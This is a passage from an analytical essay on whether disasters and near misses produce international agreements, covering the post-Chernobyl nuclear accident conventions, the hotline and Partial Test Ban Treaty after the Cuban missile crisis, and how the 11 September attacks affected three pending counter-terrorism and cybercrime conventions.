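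Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a lower threshold for warnings, under which a country would have to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own people. Switzerland's expert argued that a warning was hardly early if it depended on radioactive material reaching another country. Some experts answered that this went beyond the board's instructions, and the proposal failed.

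The Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal would have applied at Chernobyl once Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town next to the plant, on the afternoon of 27 April, more than a day before they announced the accident. Under the rule that governments adopted, the duty to notify depends on whether a release may have significant effects abroad, and the country where the accident happened makes the first judgement. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, blamed the delay on officials' failure to realise how large the accident was and that contamination would spread abroad. Officials who made the same mistake under the convention might still believe they did not have to notify other countries.

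The experts also left out some of the guidelines' recommendations. The guidelines contain a chapter on emergency plans that neighbouring countries would prepare and test together. Iran's expert proposed mentioning advance emergency planning in the notification convention, but withdrew the idea after his American colleague opposed it. Argentina's expert complained that the convention did not reflect all the recommendations in INFCIRC/321. He also regretted the loss of an article that would have required affected countries to share their measurements of contamination.

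Neither convention requires the country where an accident happens to pay for damage abroad. West European governments said Chernobyl had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the restrictions on food had been unnecessary. Negotiators could agree quickly with the Soviet Union because they postponed the dispute over who should pay. Blix called the notification convention the "common denominator" that was achievable at the time.

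### Why did the Soviet Union agree?

Gorbachev had been in power for 13 months when the reactor exploded, and he had already begun to speak of glasnost, or openness. But his government said nothing in public about the accident for nearly three days. Glasnost alone therefore does not explain why the Soviet Union accepted a duty to warn other countries less than five months later.

The accident alone is not a complete explanation either. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and the Soviet government hid the accident for about three decades. The comparison is imperfect because that fallout stayed mostly inside the country, while in 1986 foreign instruments had made secrecy impossible. Even then, a different leader might have admitted as little as possible. In September 1986, Soviet negotiators at a conference in Stockholm also agreed to let foreign inspectors check military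 activities in Europe. That concession did not directly concern reactors, and it suggests that Soviet attitudes to outside scrutiny were already changing.

The accident and Gorbachev's wider policy probably both contributed. The accident made silence damaging for the Soviet government, and the policy made cooperation an acceptable response. Records of the Soviet leadership's discussions before Gorbachev's speech of 14 May would be better evidence than the speech, because he was under criticism abroad and had good reason to present the proposals as his own initiative.

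Soviet cooperation on reactor safety had also begun before Gorbachev. Soviet experts attended the 1982 meeting that chose guidelines over a convention and the 1984 meeting that wrote the guidelines on warnings. In 1983 the Soviet Union agreed to join an IAEA system for reporting reactor incidents, and that September it reported a serious accident for the first time, a fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia. GAO found that the United States was delaying its own participation because it feared the Soviet Union would receive more information than it gave.

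This history fits poorly with the claim that Chernobyl forced through agreements the Cold War had blocked. East–West distrust did limit the exchange of technical information. But the recorded objections to an assistance convention were about need, liability, time and domestic control, and GAO does not describe them as a dispute between the two blocs. In the final weeks of the 1986 talks, the United States was the one of the two superpowers that had to make what its own expert called a major concession.

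### A shock without a treaty

A frightening reactor accident is not enough to produce a binding agreement, since Three Mile Island did not produce one. Model agreements had existed for 12 years when it happened, and two years later governments had an American proposal for a convention, but they chose guidelines instead.

Unlike Chernobyl, Three Mile Island caused no significant harm in other countries. It gave governments a reason to think about helping each other, but nobody abroad had to throw away food because of it. After Chernobyl, governments that wanted to keep building nuclear plants had to answer frightened voters. Italy's expert said it would be difficult to continue developing nuclear power without public support. Many delegations emphasised that the conventions would help restore confidence, so a treaty on accidents also served the interests of countries with large nuclear industries.

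American authorities quickly disclosed the accident at Three Mile Island, so there was less reason to demand a duty to warn. Chernobyl was also far more destructive, so the different results cannot be attributed to cross-border harm alone. In an IAEA record, an Italian delegate cited the demands of world opinion after Three Mile Island and "especially" after Chernobyl, which suggests that the accidents' effects accumulated.

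Three Mile Island also contributed to the text of the 1986 conventions. The American initiative and the two sets of guidelines followed that accident, and negotiators used the results after Chernobyl. This fits the pattern in which one disaster leads governments to prepare proposals and a later one gets the credit when they become law. The process had begun before Three Mile Island, however, as the IAEA's work in the 1960s shows.

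### Fukushima and the limits of a second shock

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. A treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, had already been adopted in 1994. Its members commit to general safety principles and submit reports for other members to review.

Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the convention stricter. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and to limit any release that could contaminate land for years. Operators of existing plants would have had to make improvements towards the same goal. At a conference in Vienna in February 2015, governments did not reach consensus on the amendment. They instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding.

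Governments thus had a severe accident, a specific text and an existing convention, but they did not adopt a binding rule. Cost is one likely explanation. The 1986 convention on notification required governments to do little more than maintain a contact point and a telephone line, and use them. The Swiss amendment could have forced owners of old reactors to pay for major changes. The United States, which had more reactors than any other country, opposed it and argued that ratification would take years. The amendment also dealt with the subject that many governments had wanted to keep under national control in 1985.

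Fukushima is an imperfect test, because most of its airborne radioactive material drifted over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries had less reason to demand stricter rules than Europe had in 1986. An existing treaty may also have reduced the pressure for a new one, since governments could promise safety checks and tougher reviews without changing the law. Still, the comparison makes it harder to attribute the conventions that followed Chernobyl to the size of the shock. The duties agreed in 1986 were light, which must also have helped governments accept them.

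### How much does the 1994 convention owe to Chernobyl?

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came eight years after Chernobyl, and its connection to the accident is debatable. In 1986, governments postponed the harder question of common rules for reactor safety. Work on a safety convention then made little progress until, in 1990, members of the European Community proposed an international conference, which met in September 1991. Experts drafted the convention in seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, according to an IAEA account.

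The delay suggests that Chernobyl was not enough by itself. Between 1989 and 1991, the Soviet bloc and then the Soviet Union collapsed, which gave Western governments better access to Soviet-designed reactors and more reason to worry about who was maintaining them. East European governments wanted Western help and had more reason to accept scrutiny.

But without Chernobyl, those reactors would have seemed less alarming. The accident probably raised the chance of a safety convention in the 1990s, but the political changes better explain when the talks began. The 1986 conventions are much stronger evidence of the accident's influence, because governments proposed, drafted and adopted them within five months of the accident and gave it as their reason.

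### What Chernobyl changed

Over the five years to 1991, Chernobyl probably caused the conventions rather than only deciding when they came. The United States had tried to get a convention on assistance and given up, and there were no talks on a global duty to warn. Nothing in the record suggests that governments would have adopted binding agreements on either subject by 1991 without a serious accident.

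It is harder to say whether the accident guidelines would eventually have become binding without Chernobyl, because voluntary IAEA rules had already led to a treaty without a comparable disaster. The IAEA published recommendations on protecting nuclear material from theft in 1972, and governments adopted the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1979. If the accident guidelines had also taken seven years to lead to a treaty, binding agreements would have come in about 1991 or 1992.

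A rough calculation gives some idea of the uncertainty. Suppose a historian knows only that an event has not happened in N years, and at the start considered every possible yearly chance equally likely. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance that it will not happen in the next n years:

(N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

By 1986, governments had gone 19 years without a global convention, counting from the model agreements of 1967. On that count, the chance of another ten years without one was 20/30, or 67%, and the chance of another 20 years was 50%. Counting from the American proposal of 1981 gives only five years without a convention, and lowers the chances to 38% and 23%. The State Department's forecast supports the higher figures, while the treaty on nuclear material supports the lower ones. The end of the Cold War might also have made agreement easier.

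Without the accident, binding agreements might therefore have come anywhere from about 1991 to well after 2000. If the early date is right, Chernobyl brought them forward by five years. If the late date is right, there would have been no binding agreements even 15 or 20 years later without it. The case for a large effect is stronger than in the ozone talks, where governments had set a date for a binding protocol before they learned of the ozone hole.

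The accident also clearly changed the content of the rules, making them binding and extending warnings beyond close neighbours to every country that might be affected. The guidelines supplied most of the other details, and without them the experts would have struggled to finish in four weeks. The hurry is probably also why joint emergency planning, compensation and a lower threshold for warnings were dropped from the agreement or never entered it.

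The accident probably also greatly increased participation. Watanabe lists 68 states that had signed or ratified the notification convention by August 1987, less than a year after its adoption. The convention on nuclear material, which was almost eight years old, had attracted 46 states and the European atomic energy community. That convention required more of its members, including changes to criminal law, so the accident does not explain the whole difference. The accident also did not persuade every state. Argentina, whose expert had criticised both of the 1986 texts, was missing from both lists.

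## Did the Cuban missile crisis produce the hotline and the test ban?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a near miss, unlike Chernobyl, which spread fallout across Europe. American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to the island. On 28 October, after almost two weeks in which war seemed possible, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

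The United States and the Soviet Union reached two agreements within ten months of the crisis. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty), which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. Both ideas were older than the crisis, though popular histories often present them as its lessons. Before October 1962 the hotline was a minor clause in two disarmament plans, and the test ban had been under negotiation for four years and already existed as a draft treaty.

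### A clause in two disarmament plans

PNND, a network of legislators who support nuclear disarmament, dates the idea of a hotline and the first drafts to 1954. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a later start. In 1954 the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack, which is a different subject. The earliest proposal for a link between leaders in that history is from 18 April 1962, when an American plan for general disarmament called for "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government and with the UN Secretary-General. The Soviet Union added a similar clause to its own plan on 16 July.

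Both governments had therefore accepted the idea three months before the crisis. But the Soviet clause came only as part of a plan for complete disarmament, which neither side expected to carry out soon, so the hotline had no obvious route to adoption.

The crisis showed that slow communication could be dangerous. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full, because embassy staff had to translate, encode and send it in sections. Before Kennedy's advisers had finished a reply, a harsher message arrived demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The next day, Khrushchev had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read out on Moscow radio because ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow.

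On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed in Geneva that governments adopt measures against accidental war without waiting for a disarmament treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes the link as teletype machines, not telephones, connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

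Without the crisis, the two governments probably would not have agreed to the hotline within about five years. The crisis gave both a reason to take one modest measure out of a stalled disarmament package. Over 20 years, the crisis more likely affected only when the hotline came, because neither side gained by refusing a link and later emergencies would have exposed the same need. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, for example, the United States used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements. Soviet instructions from the summer of 1962 could weaken the five-year conclusion if they showed that Moscow was already willing to treat the link separately from the package.

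The crisis may also have changed the agreement's content. The 1962 plans would have included the UN Secretary-General, but the final agreement connected only the two governments whose messages had been delayed. The crisis had little or no effect on participation, since those two governments were the only parties.

### Castle Bravo and the first test ban talks

The test ban began with an earlier disaster. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of 8 megatons (8 million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread hundreds of miles and reached the crew of the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom later died. In April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

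*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford 2003), shows that the White House soon took notice of the protests. In May 1954, President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers that a moratorium might help, because everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, wanted to continue testing, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule it.

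The deadlock eased in 1958. The Soviet Union announced in March that it was stopping its tests, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect violations of a ban. Treaty talks opened on 31 October, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain soon stopped testing while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of cooperation between rivals, attributes the difficulties that followed to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition for world opinion. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later.

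### Why inspections blocked a complete ban

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces radioactive particles and sound waves that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. American sensors picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. A small underground explosion is harder to identify because its vibrations resemble those of an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

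In 1960 American officials proposed inspecting a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify, or about 20 a year, which implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections. If ten of the 100 tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 90% chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, 58% with eight, and 27% with three. Intelligence reports would have improved these odds, but three inspections would still have been a weak deterrent.

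By 1962 better research had shown that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than American experts had thought, which made a smaller quota of inspections easier to defend. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections. But inspections would have revealed more than secret tests. Eisenhower had valued them as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev, who called the inspectors spies, later wrote that they would have discovered his country's relative weakness.

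Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors. Burr and Montford's documents and the leaders' letters show that both sides had considered versions of this solution before the crisis.

| Date | Proposal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | West: ban tests in the atmosphere | The Soviet Union insisted on a complete ban |
| September 1961 | West: ban tests in the atmosphere, without inspections | The Soviet Union refused |
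| November 1961 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and suspend underground tests without inspections | The West refused |
| August 1962 | West: a full draft treaty covering the same three environments, with underground tests allowed | The Soviet Union refused |
| September 1962 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the three environments and suspend underground tests for five years | Kennedy pressed for a complete ban with inspections |
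| July 1963 | Soviet Union: ban tests in the three environments, with underground tests allowed | The West accepted |

A month before the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed mainly about whether a partial ban should come with a pause of a few years in underground tests, without inspections. In his letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) offered to ban tests in three environments but said it would be wrong to leave the question of underground tests open. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that they could surely agree on a number of inspections. He had good reason to distrust another uninspected moratorium, because the last one had ended with a surprise series of Soviet tests.

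However, the September letter is weaker evidence that an agreement was coming than it appears. Khrushchev wrote it while his missiles were on their way to Cuba, and he also used it to complain about American policy there. He may have written it mainly to keep Kennedy calm.

### Nine months from the crisis to the treaty

Kennedy and Khrushchev returned to arms control as soon as the danger passed. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their letters of 28 October quotes Kennedy's hope for progress "as we step back from danger". His priorities were limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and agreeing a test ban.

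At first, the two sides went back to negotiating a complete ban. On 19 December, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year, after about a year of insisting that none were necessary. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, but Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections but corrected the number. When talks resumed in January, Kennedy had privately authorised his officials to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador he would not add "a single one".

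By April 1963 the prospects for a test ban looked poor. Kennedy faced opposition from his military chiefs and from senators who thought even the American position on inspections was too lenient. Khrushchev continued to reject a partial ban until late spring, more than six months after the crisis.

Private letters among Khrushchev, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the talks going. On 10 June, Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University in Washington and announced that the United States would not resume atmospheric tests if other countries refrained. Khrushchev praised the speech. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no suspension of underground tests. Kennedy's advisers were still unsure on 9 July whether they could get such a treaty, according to the journal of Glenn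 Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Negotiators began talks in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a text in ten days. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official guide to the American records, the Soviet Union accepted the Western draft of August 1962 with two exceptions. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Soviet negotiators accepted a right to withdraw. The governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

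### The case for the crisis

Seaborg, one of the best-placed witnesses, thought the crisis mattered. His 1981 memoir, *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, describes trust between the leaders growing gradually, starting with the peaceful end of the crisis. The two leaders' letters support his account, since they began a new exchange on arms control the day the crisis ended. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, also says that Kennedy immediately increased his efforts to limit testing.

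Trust may have mattered even though a partial ban needed no inspectors. Each government had to believe that the other would not use the treaty as cover to prepare a sudden series of tests, as the Soviet Union had done during the moratorium. Kennedy's success in Cuba may also have helped him defend a compromise at home, although that is hard to prove.

By October 1962, when the crisis began, governments had been negotiating a test ban for four years. In the spring of 1960 they had narrowed a threshold version to two main issues, the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. Some accounts therefore give the crisis too much credit. The Foreign Service Journal (2020), for example, credits it with "the first impetus to pursue true nuclear arms control".

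### Fallout, China and Germany

Many historians and campaigners give more weight to other pressures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* traces the treaty mainly to fear of fallout. That fear explains why governments wanted to end atmospheric tests, and why Khrushchev thought a partial ban would satisfy world opinion. But people had been protesting against fallout since 1954, so fear of it alone does not explain why he accepted in July 1963 what he had refused in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The pressure had probably grown, since the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

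The timing of the test ban fits the Soviet split with China better than it fits the missile crisis. China was developing a bomb and opposed a ban, while its alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down. In June 1963 the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, predicted that the chance of a ban would depend on the coming talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties. Khrushchev made his offer three days before those talks opened, and they went badly. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, concluded that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

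This explanation has an American side too. Wang (2020) recounts Gordon Chang's argument that Kennedy had tried since taking office to divide China from the Soviet Union, and that this policy culminated in the test ban. Later historians have revised Chang's account. Harriman also found Khrushchev unwilling to discuss joint action against the Chinese bomb, so the two governments did not share a plan.

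The dispute with China was partly connected to the crisis. Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending the missiles and of surrender for removing them. If the crisis deepened the split, and the split made Khrushchev willing to sign, the crisis helped cause the treaty in a way unrelated to fear of nuclear war.

The Soviet Union was also worried about Germany. The United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships under joint NATO command, and Soviet leaders feared it would bring West Germany closer to having its own nuclear weapons. In Moscow, Khrushchev asked for a non-aggression pact between the two alliances and a German peace treaty as well as the test ban. The title of the historian Vojtech Mastny's article, *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty: a missed opportunity for Détente?* (2008), raises the possibility of a larger settlement. Harriman avoided discussing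 one, and reported that Khrushchev would accept the ban without the pact, according to the Office of the Historian. Concern about Germany may therefore explain why Khrushchev wanted better relations, but he did not make his consent to the ban depend on resolving it.

An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the same pressure led the Soviet Union first to put missiles in Cuba and later to accept the test ban. If so, the Soviet Union might have accepted the ban even if Khrushchev had never sent the missiles.

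### Would a partial ban have come by 1965?

If Khrushchev had decided in the spring of 1962 not to send missiles to Cuba, the Western draft, the protests against fallout and the quarrel with China would all still have existed.

Laplace's rule, applied earlier to the nuclear accident conventions, gives a starting estimate of the chance of a partial test ban by the end of 1965, based only on the record before the crisis. Western governments had first offered an atmospheric ban in April 1959, three and a half years before the crisis. The chance of another 3.2 years without a partial ban was (3.5 + 1) / (3.5 + 3.2 + 1), or 58%, so the chance of getting one was 42%.

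The evidence from 1962 suggests a higher figure. The two sides had moved closer, a full text was ready, and both were finishing large series of tests. But the opportunity might not have lasted. Kennedy died in November 1963. In October 1964, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him, and two days later China tested its first bomb. A treaty after that would have come too late to put pressure on China before its first test. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, also wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but CNA finds that the dispute over the NATO fleet obstructed his talks with the Soviet Union on the spread of nuclear weapons until 1966.

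Without the crisis, there would have been perhaps a 60% chance of a partial ban by the end of 1965. The crisis probably brought the treaty forward by a year or two, but there is a substantial chance that the treaty would otherwise have been delayed much longer.

Soviet records from September 1962 to July 1963 would improve this estimate most, because Khrushchev made the decisive concession. A paper from before the crisis that recommended dropping the demand to suspend underground tests would strongly support the view that the treaty was coming anyway. Minutes in which he told colleagues that Cuba had changed his mind would be evidence against it. If the discussions before his July speech were mostly about China, the crisis probably had at most an indirect effect. Kennedy's papers also matter, because if he was willing to accept a short suspension of underground tests, the leaders could have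 closed the gap before the United States discovered the missiles.

### Partial or complete?

The crisis did little to make governments choose a partial ban over a complete one. Western governments had already prepared the partial version as a fallback in August 1962. After the crisis, Khrushchev revived the prospect of a complete ban by offering to accept three inspections. Kennedy's private minimum was five, so the two sides were closer on the number than they had ever been, but they failed to agree for the same reasons as before. During the crisis, in October 1962, the Soviet secret police arrested Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who was spying for the West. This may have made agreement harder, because it can only have increased Khrushchev's suspicion of inspectors.

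The American Senate was another obstacle to a complete ban. It approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19, but only after the military chiefs had agreed to support it in exchange for an active programme of underground tests and other safeguards. A complete ban would have ruled out those tests, and would have had trouble winning the two-thirds majority it needed.

The crisis had little effect on the treaty's content, since most of the final text came from a draft written in August 1962, before the crisis. It probably had little effect on participation either. More than 100 countries eventually joined, mostly because of fear of fallout and the support of both superpowers. France and China refused, and the crisis may have hardened China's refusal by damaging its relations with the Soviet Union.

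### Can a near miss work like a disaster?

Castle Bravo injured people and put a test ban on the international agenda, but governments did not sign one until nine years later, just over nine months after the peak of the missile crisis, which caused few deaths. They had spent much of the time after Bravo preparing the proposals they used in 1963, so the shorter gap after the crisis does not show that near misses do more than disasters to produce agreements.

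Earlier confrontations between the same governments had damaged the talks. In May 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane just before a Paris summit at which leaders might have settled the remaining issues, and the summit collapsed. The Berlin crisis of 1961 helped end the moratorium. Cuba probably had a different effect partly because it ended in a bargain, which gave each leader evidence that the other would step back to avoid war. In Zartman's terms, the near miss made continued confrontation look painful and showed a way out.

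The hotline is the clearest example of a near miss producing an agreement. The crisis had exposed a specific fault, slow communication between Washington and Moscow, that both governments could fix easily. The hotline is also an obvious precedent for the channels proposed for AI incidents. The test ban addressed a different danger. It would not have kept missiles out of Cuba, so fear of another crisis gave governments only a general reason to sign it.

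A near miss can also change policy only as far as governments know about it. American officials estimated that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba, but there were 43,000 Soviet troops, according to Unredacted (2010), the National Security Archive's blog. Some had nuclear cruise missiles within 15 miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay. Kennedy did not know this in 1963, so that year's agreements reflected a smaller danger than the one he had faced.

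## What happens when a disaster strikes while a text is already pending?

A Western draft of the test ban was two months old when the missile crisis began. The attacks of 11 September 2001 allow a broader comparison, because they struck when several texts were at different stages. Members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist militant group, hijacked four airliners, crashed two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon near Washington, and killed almost 3,000 people. That morning, three conventions stood as follows:

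- The UN General Assembly had adopted a convention against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but it was not yet in force.
- Experts at the Council of Europe, a human rights and legal organisation separate from the European Union, had finished a convention on cybercrime, which ministers had yet to adopt.
- UN members were negotiating a general convention against terrorism.

States soon joined the financing convention in large numbers. The cybercrime convention opened for signature that November. Twenty-five years later, governments still have not adopted the general convention.

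### From four parties to 155

The financing convention requires states to criminalize raising money for terrorism and to freeze such money when they find it. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. The entry *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, gives the date each state joined.

| Date | Parties | New parties per month since the previous date |
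|---|---|---|
| Day before the attacks | 4 | 0.2 (since January 2000) |
| One year after | 44 | 3.3 |
| Two years after | 92 | 4.0 |
| Five years after | 155 | 1.8 |

Only Botswana, Sri Lanka, Britain and Uzbekistan had joined the Terrorist Financing Convention before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Antigua and Barbuda became the 22nd party six months later, on 11 March 2002, and the convention entered into force in April.

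A 1997 convention against terrorist bombings is the better guide to when the financing convention would have entered into force without the attacks, because the same UN committee wrote both and both needed 22 ratifications. The bombings convention entered into force in May 2001, 40 months after opening for signature. On that schedule, the financing convention would have entered into force in May 2003, so the attacks brought the date forward by about 13 months. Projecting from the financing convention's own earlier ratification rate gives 2009, which is too late because ratifications usually start slowly while governments change their laws. The attacks had a larger effect on participation. By the end of April 2003 the financing convention had 81 parties, compared with about 22 on the bombings convention's schedule.

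Signatures are weaker evidence than ratifications because the signing period closed on 31 December 2001, while ratification had no deadline. In the 20 months before the attacks 43 states signed, and 89 more signed between the attacks and the deadline, but there would have been some rush to sign even without the attacks. Of those 89 states, 48 signed between 10 and 16 November, when leaders were in New York for the UN's annual debate, which the attacks had delayed from September. A shared date thus helped turn alarm into signatures, as Manulak's work on anniversaries would predict.

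More states joined in the second year than in the first, although public attention was presumably fading. Parliaments need time to approve a treaty, and governments were also under lasting pressure to join. In October 2001 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, told countries to ratify the convention immediately. It can blacklist countries that ignore its standards, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. Iran joined in October 2025, while on the blacklist.

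The convention now has about 190 parties. Most of them would probably have joined within 25 years without the attacks, so the attacks increased participation most in the first few years. Governments had already adopted the convention, so the attacks did not affect its content.

### A convention that was finished in June

The cybercrime convention requires member countries to criminalise offences such as hacking and computer fraud, and helps police obtain electronic evidence from abroad. Ministers adopted it on 8 November 2001, and 30 states signed it in Budapest on 23 November, just over ten weeks after the 11 September attacks. From these dates alone, a reader could mistake it for a response to terrorism.

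In 1997, the Council of Europe set up a committee to draft the Convention on Cybercrime, and its senior committee on crime approved the final draft in June 2001. Only formal steps remained when the September 11 attacks happened. The attacks came too late to shape the articles and could have moved the signing by a few weeks at most. Crediting them with the convention is the same error as crediting the sinking of the *Titanic* with the radio conference that opened 50 days later.

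The attacks did not make states hurry to ratify the convention either. It needed only five ratifications but did not enter into force until July 2004. By then the financing convention, which needed 22, had been in force for more than two years. The hijackers had needed money, and investigators could trace it, but the attacks did not depend on computer crime. A pending treaty seems to gain from a disaster only if people can see how the treaty would have helped.

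### The draft that governments never adopted

Existing UN treaties dealt with particular crimes, such as hijacking and hostage-taking, and the general convention would fill the gaps between them. India first proposed it in 1996, according to the Greek Herald's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*, and governments began negotiating India's 27-article draft in February 2001.

At first the attacks seemed to help. A working group met in New York that October and agreed on most of the articles. By January 2002 only three remained in serious dispute, according to the United Nations press release *Political Will, Compromise Needed to Bridge Divide on Remaining Convention Provisions* (2002). They concerned the definition of terrorism, its relation to liberation movements, and the treatment of armed forces.

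Governments had accepted a definition two years earlier. The *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* covers offences under older treaties, as well as any act meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or anyone else "not taking an active part in the hostilities" in an armed conflict, if its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to act. The draft general convention, printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2002), kept the test of purpose but covered unlawfully killing or injuring "any person", as well as serious damage to property.

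Suppose an armed group attacks a foreign army's barracks to make the army leave. The financing convention's general definition does not cover the attack if the soldiers are taking part in hostilities. The wider draft might, since the attack is meant to compel a government. Whether the attackers were terrorists would then depend largely on article 18 of the draft, which listed the activities it would not govern. Negotiators were considering two versions of that article, one from the coordinator of the talks and one from members of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, a group of mainly Muslim states.

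| Point in dispute | Coordinator's text | Islamic Conference's text | What the difference would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt during armed conflict | "Armed forces" | "Parties" to the conflict | "Parties" more clearly includes armed groups that are not state armies |
| Foreign occupation | Not mentioned | Expressly included | Fighters resisting an occupation would have a stronger claim to exemption |
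| A state's military on official duty | Exempt if other international law "governs" its acts | Exempt only if its acts are "in conformity" with international law | Under the second wording, a state's unlawful military acts could count as terrorism |

Even with an exemption, fighters who deliberately killed civilians would still have committed war crimes under the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2001) asked negotiators that October to add an article guaranteeing that the convention would respect those laws and human rights law. But many governments cared about whom the treaty would label terrorists. Arab states did not want it to describe Palestinian fighters that way, and Pakistan took a similar view of militants in Kashmir. Israel and India would not accept an exemption for the people attacking them.

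On 31 January 2002, Richard Rowe, the Australian diplomat who coordinated the talks, said that the other open points would be resolved if governments could settle article 18 (United Nations, *Agreement on Comprehensive International Convention on Terrorism 'Elusive'*, 2002). The number of agreed articles therefore made the treaty look closer than it was. In *Negotiating the draft Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism*, Hmoud (2006) still listed the definition of the crime among the main issues.

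The attacks convinced governments that terrorism was more dangerous than they had thought, but gave them no new information about whether people under occupation may use force. The attacks probably also made the dispute harder to settle, because states now risked sanctions, or even invasion, if others accused them of supporting terrorists. In Soifer's terms, the shock loosened constraints on many kinds of action against terrorism, but there was still no wording that both sides could accept, which was the productive condition.

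A second explanation is that the general convention became less necessary. States could pursue most terrorists without it once they had joined the financing convention and the Security Council had imposed its own rules. Some delegates still made a version of this argument in 2024. Pieris (2024), in *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*, recorded one view that the work should not duplicate or damage existing policies, and another that states should concentrate on the treaties they already had. He also recorded calls to keep terrorism distinct from peoples' right to self-determination, so both obstacles have lasted.

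The talks are barely continuing. The working group met twice in autumn 2025, and that November the UN's legal committee recommended setting up another group in 2026 "with a view to finalizing" the draft, according to the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*. In July 2026 the General Assembly urged governments to make every effort to adopt the convention, an Indian news agency reported in Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*. But governments can support a convention in principle for decades without accepting any particular version of article 18, and the 140 to 3 vote was on a broad review of counter-terrorism policy, which the United States opposed as bloated.

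The general convention is the clearest evidence that a draft and a disaster together do not suffice.

The same committee had another stalled draft, on nuclear terrorism. Its text was almost complete before the attacks, but governments disagreed about whether it should apply to the actions of armed forces. The attacks did not immediately end that dispute either. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in April 2005. The final text exempts the activities of armed forces in wartime and expressly leaves open whether states may legally use nuclear weapons. This wording let each side keep its position. Such a compromise was easier for a treaty about nuclear material, which few liberation movements were likely to use, than for one about all political violence.

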